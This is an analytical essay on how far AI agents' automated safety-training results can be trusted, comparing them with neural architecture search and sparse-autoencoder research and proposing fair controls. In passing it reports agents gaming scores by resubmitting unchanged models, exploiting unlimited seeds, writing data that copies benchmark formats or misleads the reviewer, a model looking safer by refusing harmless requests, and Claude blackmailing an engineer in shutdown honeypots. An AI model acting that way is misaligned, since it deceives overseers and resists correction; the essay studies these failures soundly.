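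### How the agents searched

Each alignment failure had its own team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. Before they started, four other agents surveyed the literature and wrote up each published method as a short recipe. Each agent then repeated this loop for up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped improving:

1. Read the survey, the leaderboard and the other agents' findings, and search the web.
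2. Choose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a larger model.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, and post its scores and code on a forum that all five agents can read.

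The target models had 2 to 7 billion weights. Without the ban on copying, Claude could have raised the scores by writing good answers for these models to imitate. The agents knew which benchmarks counted and how the starting model scored on them, but never saw the test examples.

A method's overall score is the geometric mean of the headroom closed on its *k* benchmarks, *c*₁ to *c*<sub>k</sub>:

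$$(c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_k)^{1/k}$$

The geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven across benchmarks. For example, the winning method for sycophancy closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was 26.4%, which implies only about 8% on the third. An ordinary average of the three would have been about 36%.

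### Compared with the starting model

Comparing a trained model with its starting point tests whether the training helped at all. For each failure, the table shows the best method that passed the capability checks. The figures come from the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Headroom closed |
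|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and ignores what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
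| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 221 | 26% |

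Selection bias inflates these scores, but even the 26% for sycophancy is well above the 9% of the gap that luck appeared to close in the earlier example of 150 useless methods and four benchmarks. A few agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one of them called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer, but none of those methods reached the top three.

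#### Tests the agents did not optimise

The top method for every failure also beat the starting model on a held-out benchmark, though some of these benchmarks were more demanding than others. For deception, the held-out benchmark was a different dataset with a new kind of scenario. For power seeking, it was unseen games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for, and for privacy, it was another part of the benchmark they had optimised for.

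A method can pass a held-out test and still be narrow. When the search used a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method failed on two related tests but still closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection.

Chen and colleagues also ran searches on jailbreaks in which each of three eight-agent teams optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the headroom on its own team's benchmark. On three other benchmarks, the average score of each team's winning method changed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gains therefore seem to carry over only when agents optimise several benchmarks at once.

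The Petri audits are a better test, because an auditing model invents new scenarios and talks to the target for up to five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. Winning methods improved on the starting models for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Chen and colleagues also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted on both the held-out benchmarks and Petri. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the Claude models that did the research, checked it for cheating and graded the final test may share blind spots.

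A higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. In one run on sycophancy, the agents could only test methods that a language model judged surprising. The best of these closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the ordinary run. But it did worse in the Petri audit, where the trained model was only slightly safer than the starting model. On deception, a method that scored just above zero made the model significantly worse in the audit (8.1, compared with 7.5 before training).

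#### What the training cost

The capability checks tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions (IFEval). A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the starting model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method would fail only if the model's score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

All ten winning methods lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is within the margin of error, but if the training had no effect, ten independent runs would all show drops only about once in 1,000 times. The runs were not fully independent, because they used the same prompts and some shared a starting model, but chance is still a poor explanation. The reward-hacking winner, which had the highest safety score, also lost 10 points in mathematics.

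The loss could explain part of the safety gain on prompt injection and jailbreaks, because a model that follows instructions less well may also obey fewer hidden or harmful ones.

A model can also score as safer simply by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues ran larger searches on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. In each search, twelve agents with eight GPUs each worked for a week to improve ten Petri scores at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the safety gap, by a measure that also counts how many of the ten scores improved. It failed a check because the model refused more harmless requests, and the best accepted submission closed 21.6%.

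Each of these searches could use about 16,000 GPU-hours, and the results were again compared only with the starting model. The agents also optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### Compared with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose training methods, with up to eight hours per idea. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The study team implemented each idea, trained the target model with three seeds and scored the result. The 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores.

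| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Best agent method | Hours until the agents were ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 51% or 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23%* | 41% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% or 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |

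\* Failed the capability check. Where the table gives two scores, the higher one probably failed it too.

The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a team of five would have spent about $130 by then, plus GPU costs. A single human idea could cost up to $1,200. The agents were a good deal for someone who wants a method that scores well on these benchmarks.

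But winning on all seven failures says little about whether the agents had better ideas, because they had so many more attempts. Suppose human and agent methods were equally good on average and equally varied. With 163 agent methods and six human ideas on deception, the best of the 169 would come from an agent 96 per cent of the time. Multiplying the corresponding chances for all seven failures gives

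$$\frac{163}{169} \times \frac{152}{159} \times \frac{162}{163} \times \frac{221}{225} \times \frac{151}{154} \times \frac{44}{49} \times \frac{170}{174} \approx 0.77$$

So the agents would have won on all seven about three times in four without having better ideas.

The size of the wins is more informative, and the gaps on jailbreaks and prompt injection are very large. But part of each gap exists because the human ideas were not revised after testing. A method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, and all nine human ideas on reward hacking and social bias scored zero. An agent whose first attempt failed this way could see which benchmark hadn't improved and try again.

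On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were similar. Both address a model that states a fact correctly when asked plainly but contradicts it under pressure, and both train the model to give its honest answer in either case. The human idea concentrates on prompts where pressure actually changes the model's answer. The agent's method adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement in them is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without also contradicting true ones. The human proposal described its settings as "starting values to tune", but its author never got to tune them, so the difference in scores may reflect tuning more than the quality of the idea.

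Anthropic's public summary of the study features a comparison more favorable to the agents, in which they closed 85% of the headroom on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The best agent method closed 82% and the best human method 68%, or 51% if only ideas that passed the capability check count. The summary also says that the best agent method was 20% better than the best human one, but that this is not a direct comparison because the humans could not iterate. Chen and colleagues make the same point, and the revised abstract of their paper describes the human methods as "one-shot", which the first version did not.

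In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents iterate on human ideas. They started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. This suggests that the agents' starting points were no better than the humans', and that most of the agents' advantage over human ideas tried only once came from repeated testing.

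The experiment doesn't show how well the human ideas could work if developed further, because the agents were free to abandon them. On jailbreaks, teams that started from five different human ideas explored more widely at first, but lost this extra variety within about 20 methods and settled on one family of methods.

Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a stronger human baseline, in which people could tune their methods. The task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The effort was still unequal,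 and only the agents could invent new methods, but expert tuning makes the baseline much harder to dismiss. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn a strong enough signal from the larger model, so a better implementation might do more.

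### Compared with Anthropic's own alignment training

In the most ambitious experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some training on alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. To keep each attempt quick, the agent could only create training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

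The released model is a demanding baseline because a professional team with a large budget built it. Coming close to it with so little data is impressive. But the agent chose its winner using the Petri audit, and the reported 65% comes from that same audit, with no separate final test. The released model also had to be trained for many purposes that the ten Petri scores do not measure.

The same difference in purpose makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's statement that the agent's solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure. A small dataset aimed at ten measured failures does a narrower job than a full alignment procedure. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

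### Which parts of the system helped?

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with parts of the system removed. The table gives the best score from the first 150 scored methods in each run, so the full system's best score is 23.3% here but 26% over its whole run.

| Internet | Literature review | Shared forum | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
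| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

The paper's main text reports that removing the forum lowered the result by about six points (from 23.3% to 17.1%) and that removing the literature review lowered it by nearly nine (from 29.4% to 20.7%). The 23.3% is from the full system, while the 29.4% is from a run that had a stored literature review but no internet access. Chen and colleagues used that run as the reference so that neither run in the literature review comparison had internet access.

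The full set of results doesn't support a firm conclusion about any part. Removing the internet raised the score by 6.1 points, about as much as removing the forum lowered it. Removing both the internet and the literature review lowered it by only 2.6 points. Each result comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these gaps. They therefore call the results suggestive.

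This variation also affects the main results, most of which come from one search per failure. The deception result looks stable, since the reported run reached 82% and several runs averaged 85%. For sycophancy, a new search with the same system could well end several points above or below 26%.

### The missing comparisons

The study did not compare the agents with a standard published method tuned using the same amount of compute. This control would have been feasible, since about 150 trials of 30 minutes each come to 75 GPU-hours per failure. The agents mostly refined published recipes, so an ordinary tuning program might have found much of the same improvement by adjusting those recipes' settings. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own better answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model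 on pairs of better and worse answers. For seven of the ten failures, a single type of training accounted for at least 88% of the methods.

An experiment on sycophancy comes closest to this control. Chen and colleagues limited the agents to certain types of training and again compared the best scores after 150 methods:

- Plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, reached 6.0% with public data and 2.9% when the agents could also create data.
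- Adding self-distillation, by training the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, raised the score to 16.5%.
- Removing all the limits on the type of training raised it to 23.3%.

Each figure again comes from one run. The gap between plain fine-tuning and the unrestricted search is probably real, because it is larger than any gap in the previous table. So an agent that tunes the most basic method for 150 rounds seems to do much worse than one that can choose its method. But self-distillation was already in the literature, and it accounts for about two thirds of the gain over plain fine-tuning with free choice of data. The unrestricted agents mainly added activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a behaviour. The winning method used steering to produce less sycophantic answers and then trained the model on them. This raised the score by about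 seven points, which could be run-to-run variation.

Limited evidence also suggests that a published recipe could rival the agents' best method. The best human proposal on deception cites earlier work in which a form of self-distillation raised Gemma-2-2B's score for avoiding sycophancy from 48.9 to about 62. That gain is about 26% of the headroom, the same share as the agents' best method achieved. The match is partly a coincidence, since the agents worked on a different model and had to improve three benchmarks at once. A direct test would give the published recipe and the agents the same model, benchmarks and number of trials.

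The study also has no independent-sampling control like the one Gideoni and colleagues used for code. Here, Opus 4.8 would propose the same number of methods without seeing any scores. Removing the forum was not a substitute for this control, because each agent could still learn from its own earlier results.

On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Independent sampling could produce the same early progress. If methods' scores were normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected best of 40 would be 81% of the expected best of 160. The speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether learning from earlier results helped. But Chen and colleagues also found that later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones. Independent samples would show no such trend, so the agents probably did learn from their results, though how much this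 raised the best score is still unknown.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that trains models to be safer, and compares it with baselines that are closer to this control. It reports larger reductions in sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak from the agent than from "non-adaptive baselines", which do not adjust to results. Such a baseline can show whether adapting to results is useful if it has the same budget and the same freedom to choose methods as the agent.

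## Is neural architecture search a good precedent for safety research?

The argument from precedent has four premises:

1. Much of the reported advantage of NAS disappeared when people compared it with random search and tuned baselines on equal terms.
2. It disappeared because the early comparisons gave the older methods less tuning and fewer attempts, and because people had already filled the search spaces with good networks.
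3. Studies in which AI agents improve safety scores make the same kind of comparison.
4. Safety research does not differ from NAS in any way that would protect its results.

If all four are true, the agents' gains should shrink too.

The record largely supports the claims about NAS. DARTS lost four fifths of its lead over random search on text and half on images, but search kept a clear lead where candidates varied widely and the scores ranked them reliably. The claim about safety studies is true of the largest one, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test a published method or independent sampling with the same budget as the agents. The argument therefore depends mostly on how the two fields differ, and some differences strengthen the precedent while others weaken it.

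### A safety score is further from its goal

NAS researchers wanted networks that classify images correctly, and they could measure this directly by counting correct classifications. They sometimes used stand-ins for other goals. The EfficientNet search used the number of arithmetic operations as a stand-in for speed, which turned out to be a poor guide, but anyone could discover this by timing the network on a chip. Safety researchers want to know how a model will behave in use, including in rare situations where misbehaviour would do serious harm. They cannot safely create those situations, so they score the model in artificial ones. Anthropic describes audits such as Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

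A score can improve a great deal while the behaviour behind it hardly changes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with honeypots, which are invented scenarios that offer an AI an unethical way to reach its goal. In one of them, an AI that is about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of honeypot. They then trained it on similar scenarios, with these results:

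- About 10,000 examples of an AI declining the unethical option lowered the rate to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%.
- Roughly three times as much data of the better kind lowered it to about 1%.

Training on honeypots did not improve results in separate audits for other misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

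In another dataset, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the honeypot result that had needed about 85 million, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment. So gains on a safety score can carry over to other situations, though it is less clear why they did so here. Kutasov and colleagues think the model learns ethical reasoning from the advice data, not just correct answers. But Claude had also rewritten every response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the honeypot rate was 19%. Better-written responses may therefore explain part of the advantage over the honeypot data.

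NAS had a milder form of this problem. The 2016 recurrent cell did well on the text used to find it and less well on other text, but the NASNet cell, found on CIFAR-10, also worked on ImageNet.

#### Scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise simply because a model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after the practice of presenting better capabilities as progress on safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, the weighted sum that varied most across the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, where 100% means that both rank the models in the same order and −100% means that they rank them in reverse order.

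| Safety benchmark (higher scores are safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval, equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI, not seeking power in text games | −46% |
| Not giving in to a user's stated belief (sycophancy) | −67% |

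The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behave much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability.

This is less of a problem for the agents' results than it may seem, because Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared each model with itself before and after training. The winning methods also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, so greater capability probably doesn't explain the gains.

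The negative correlations are more worrying. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic and somewhat easier to jailbreak, so a method that damages a model could make it look safer on those tests. This is a reason to check whether a model that scores as safer has also become less capable, although a correlation across models does not prove that the same thing happens when one model is retrained.

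#### Errors that reviewers miss

Other researchers found the weak comparisons in NAS within about three years by running better ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that research by AI agents would correct itself as effectively. Capabilities researchers get quick feedback because they can train a model and measure what they wanted to improve. Alignment researchers have to judge what a proxy implies about behaviour they cannot observe, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at some of these judgements.

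They also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Because copies of one model share weights and training, they may all make the same mistake.

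Shared mistakes make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and are all wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 5%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this risk by using Claude models for both research and review.

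Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but don't measure how often this happens. They are mainly concerned with the overall judgement that a future, much more capable system is safe to deploy, and they accept that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. A gain on a benchmark is also much easier to check than such a judgement. Anthropic has released the code for its research system, so outsiders can rerun the searches to check the scores, but this could not show how the models would behave outside the tests.

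### Larger effects, freer search and better tests

Some differences between the fields make safety gains less likely to shrink. One is effect size, since luck explains less when effects are large. Searches on CIFAR-10 typically beat random sampling by less than half a point, whereas safety scores often move by tens of points, as the honeypot rate did.

But a weak baseline can make results misleading even when effects are large. Suppose a new method lowered the honeypot rate to 3%. It would look 12 points better than the first version of ordinary training, which reached 15%, but it would be no better than the same kind of training on better-written examples. When good tuning can move a score by tens of points, an untuned baseline can give a new method an equally large false advantage.

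Agents also have far more freedom than most NAS programs did, since they can write almost any training program instead of choosing parts for a cell. That should help, because search did best in NAS when candidates varied widely. But agents can still propose much the same idea every time, as those working on sycophancy largely did. Searching among similar ideas may add as little as it did in the DARTS space.

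The same freedom gives agents more ways to raise a score without making the model safer, as the few that resubmitted unchanged models showed.

Recent safety studies also use better tests than most early NAS papers did. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's held-out benchmarks and Petri audits make it more likely that a reported improvement is real. But these tests provide little evidence about what the search contributed, because they compare the trained model with its starting point. A good method would pass them whether it came from a clever search or a lucky first guess.

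### Simple methods against sparse autoencoders

NAS is a single precedent, and people remember it partly because its gains shrank. Past safety research led by people is another guide to what to expect. A well-documented case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for interpreting a language model's internal activity.

As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, *x*. An SAE is a small second network that approximates this list as a sum:

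$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The *d*<sub>j</sub> are directions called features, and an SAE often has tens of thousands of them. For any one piece of text, almost all the strengths *z*<sub>j</sub> are zero. The SAE learns its features without labels, and a language model then describes what seems to activate each one. Researchers hoped that features would match concepts, so that they could detect a concept by checking whether its feature is active, or steer the model by strengthening that feature.

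Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma models. One of the simpler methods, difference in means, needs only labelled examples and a subtraction:

$$w = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

Here *h*⁺ is the model's internal activity on texts that contain the concept, and *h*⁻ is its activity on texts that do not. A linear probe also uses a single direction, but learns the one that best separates the two groups.

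The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
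| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs did much worse than prompting at steering, though they beat linear probes. At detection, about nine tenths of their deficit disappeared when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, so the main problem there was finding the right feature. They acknowledge that poor descriptions explain part of the SAEs' weak results. But even the better-chosen features only matched a program that counts words. Wu and colleagues also introduced their own steering method in the same paper, so they had some interest in the outcome.

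#### A reply, and an old score

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended SAEs. They labelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and steered the larger Gemma model with them. For several of the forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. This supports the view that poor labels had held SAEs back.

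The comparison with LoRA doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. When they reran prompting with their own simpler labels, its score rose too, so LoRA might also have scored higher if they had rerun it. NAS papers often made the same mistake of comparing a new result with an older method's published score.

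#### What happened when both sides improved

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on a model's internal activity for 113 tasks, such as recognising grammatical sentences. They tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a useful addition to five ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and recorded its test score, with and without SAEs among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE on 14 tasks, but adding SAEs to the options slightly lowered average performance. Adding them did not help on average with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either.

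Kantamneni and colleagues' most instructive result came from improving the SAE classifiers first and the ordinary ones second. When both used only the model's activity at the last token of a text, SAEs beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could combine information from the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers had a good way to do the same. Anyone who had stopped after improving only the SAEs would have reported a ninefold increase. The exact figures are uncertain because these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins in 46 tasks.

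In another apparent use of SAEs, one feature led the researchers to suspect wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. An ordinary classifier turned up the same errors, although the feature was more accurate than the classifier on the mislabelled sentences. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped build one of the sets of SAEs in the study, so they had no obvious reason to want SAEs to fail.

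#### Random controls

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a control similar to random sampling in NAS. They gave SAEs random feature directions and either froze these completely or let them move only a limited distance during training. Some of the standard scores hardly changed:

- With completely frozen directions, single features classified texts with 70% accuracy, the same as for a fully trained SAE at that setting.
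- With directions that could move a little, a language model could predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it with 88% accuracy, against 90% for the trained SAE.
- On a test of changing one fact without disturbing others, the SAEs with limited movement did as well as the trained ones, but those with frozen directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 against about 0.72 to 0.74.

The limit on movement let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to learn a good deal, so the near-ties in the last two tests do not show that random features are as good as learned ones. The result for frozen directions is stronger evidence, but it is more about the test than about the SAEs, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

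Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar kinds of SAE with three seeds each and found further problems with the scores. On several metrics, each seed produced a different winner, and only 7 of 34 metrics could reliably tell the four kinds apart. At one common setting, two metrics got worse as training went on. NAS rankings were noisy too, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 at least rose when people trained networks better.

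These studies do not provide a true base rate. They cover one technique, and critics examined it because they already had doubts. SAEs are also meant to help people understand models, and tests of detection and steering only partly measure this. But the studies show that safety research by people can have the same faults as early NAS, so there is no reason to assume that the field's habits will protect the agents' results from these faults.

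### Which part of the precedent carries over

The NAS record is most useful for judging how much credit a search deserves. Comparing a search with an untuned baseline, or with too few random attempts, will make it look better than it is, whether the score counts misclassified images or unsafe answers. A well-tuned published recipe, or many independent proposals from the same language model, would therefore probably match a good part of the gains that studies now credit to the agents' search. The exact share can't be estimated from NAS, because it varied so much between search spaces.

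The record gives much less reason to doubt that the trained models improved on the tests. The DARTS image network was about as accurate as Liu and colleagues reported, and later studies mainly changed what people compared it with and how they explained its accuracy. Similarly, a model that gives fewer unsafe answers after training is still an improvement even if someone finds a simpler method that works equally well.

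Someone who needs a safer model can use a good method however it was found, but anyone deciding whether to entrust more research to agents, or to spend thousands of GPU-hours on a search, needs to know how much the search itself contributed.

Neural architecture search is a poor guide to whether a better safety score means safer behaviour in general. In the honeypot experiments, the gain from better-written examples would probably remain under equal tuning and on fresh honeypots, but training on honeypots did not improve results on the separate audits.

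## Which controls should a claimed safety gain have to pass?

NAS researchers responded to criticism of their field by writing rules for fair tests. Lindauer and Hutter (2019) set out 14 in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* and turned them into a checklist for authors and reviewers. They ask researchers to compare a search with both random sampling and random search, use the same training protocol for every method, repeat runs with different seeds, and count the resources used for tuning.

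At first, few NAS authors worked this way. Lindauer and Hutter wrote that readers who opened five recent NAS papers at random would "very likely" find most of the pitfalls. The audit by Li and Talwalkar supports this. Besides the missing seeds, they found three papers whose authors had tuned the final network, and two of the three did not document how. Incentives began to change when two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, started asking authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist. Some recent papers go much further. *OptiProxy-NAS* has a completed NAS checklist, and *LESS* reports 24 seeded searches. But these two papers don't show how common such care has become.

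Safety studies can use most of these rules unchanged. To estimate how much compute the rules would require, we can start with a search of 150 trials, like those of Chen and colleagues. If each trial takes half a GPU-hour, including scoring, the search uses 75 GPU-hours.

### Competitors on equal terms

Comparing the agents with independent sampling shows how much they gained by learning from their results. In independent sampling, the agents' language model proposes 150 methods without seeing any scores. The model needs the same instructions, literature survey and web access as the agents. It also needs a chance to repair code that crashes, or the comparison will partly measure debugging. A full run takes another 75 GPU-hours.

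A model that gets the same prompt 150 times may keep proposing the same method. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) needed varied safety proposals from one model for *TASTE*, a test of research judgement, so they put different paper summaries into the prompts. Researchers could do the same here with summaries from the agents' literature survey.

Comparing against the best published method, tuned with equal effort, guards against a weak baseline. Researchers should choose that method before the search starts, because afterwards they could pick one that loses. An ordinary tuning program then gets 150 trials to adjust the method's settings, using the same safety score as the agents. If several published methods look promising, successive halving can drop the weak ones early. The tuning takes 75 GPU-hours and some expert time, since the program needs sensible ranges for the settings, which the method's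 developers are often the best people to suggest. Gideoni and colleagues took similar care when they adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings to improve its results, even though it was competing with their own baselines.

These comparisons are fair only if every method works under the same conditions. Lindauer and Hutter define a NAS benchmark as a dataset with a fixed split, a search space, and runnable training code with fixed settings. They warn that scores from different papers are often incomparable because one of these differs. For safety methods, the starting model, permitted data, training time, capability checks and evaluator should also match. If the agents may write their own training data, the tuned published method needs access to equally good data, or the comparison will mix the value of the data with that of the search. Setting these conditions in advance takes almost no compute, and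 it can save researchers from having to rerun everything when they discover a mismatch later.

### How much more compute would random search need?

Li and Talwalkar suggested expressing what a search adds as a "multiple of random search", meaning how many times as much compute random search would need to reach the same score. A batch of independent samples is enough for an estimate. Suppose the agents first reach a certain score on their 30th trial, and 2 of 150 samples reach it too. With the samples in random order, the average number of draws up to the first success is

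$$\frac{n+1}{c+1} = \frac{151}{3} \approx 50$$

where *n* is the number of samples and *c* the number of successes. The multiple is 50/30, or about 1.7.

Such estimates are rough when successes are rare. If none of the 150 samples reached the score, the true success rate could still be as high as 2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate sampling would need 50 draws on average, so the result would only show that the multiple is probably above 1.7.

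Stating a lead as a multiple of random draws can also make a small lead look large, because extra draws raise the best score so little. If methods' scores follow a normal distribution, going from 150 draws to 1,500 raises the expected best score by only 0.7 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a 7-point lead over the best of 150 draws would therefore count as a tenfold multiple.

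*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used a similar measure, with human experts in place of random search. Models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiple of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the compute to match the best expert attempts. Since December 2025, this multiple has doubled about every 3 months for the leading models, whereas their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. A study should therefore report both the multiple and the lead in points.

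### Testing the winning method

Retraining the winner with new seeds and scoring it on new test items removes the inflation that the selection-bias formula describes. Five retrainings take only 2.5 GPU-hours. The best sample and the tuned published method need to be retrained and rescored in the same way. Otherwise, only the agents' winner would lose the part of its score that came from luck.

Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 questions for a final test, and treat 30 questions answered ten times each as equivalent. For a safety claim, 300 different prompts are better, because repetition averages out random variation in the answers but can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of 30 prompts. An evaluation cascade can save money during the search, as long as the final test doesn't reuse items from any of its stages. At least one test should also be of a different kind, to catch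 narrow methods like the prompt-injection winner that failed on two related tests.

Removing the winning method's components one at a time shows which of them produced the gain. This matters because agents tend to add parts as they search. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of every method, and for all ten failures the ratings rose as the search went on. More complex methods scored higher overall, but mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the correlation between complexity and score was weaker or reversed. A winner may therefore contain parts that do nothing for safety and perhaps damage other abilities.

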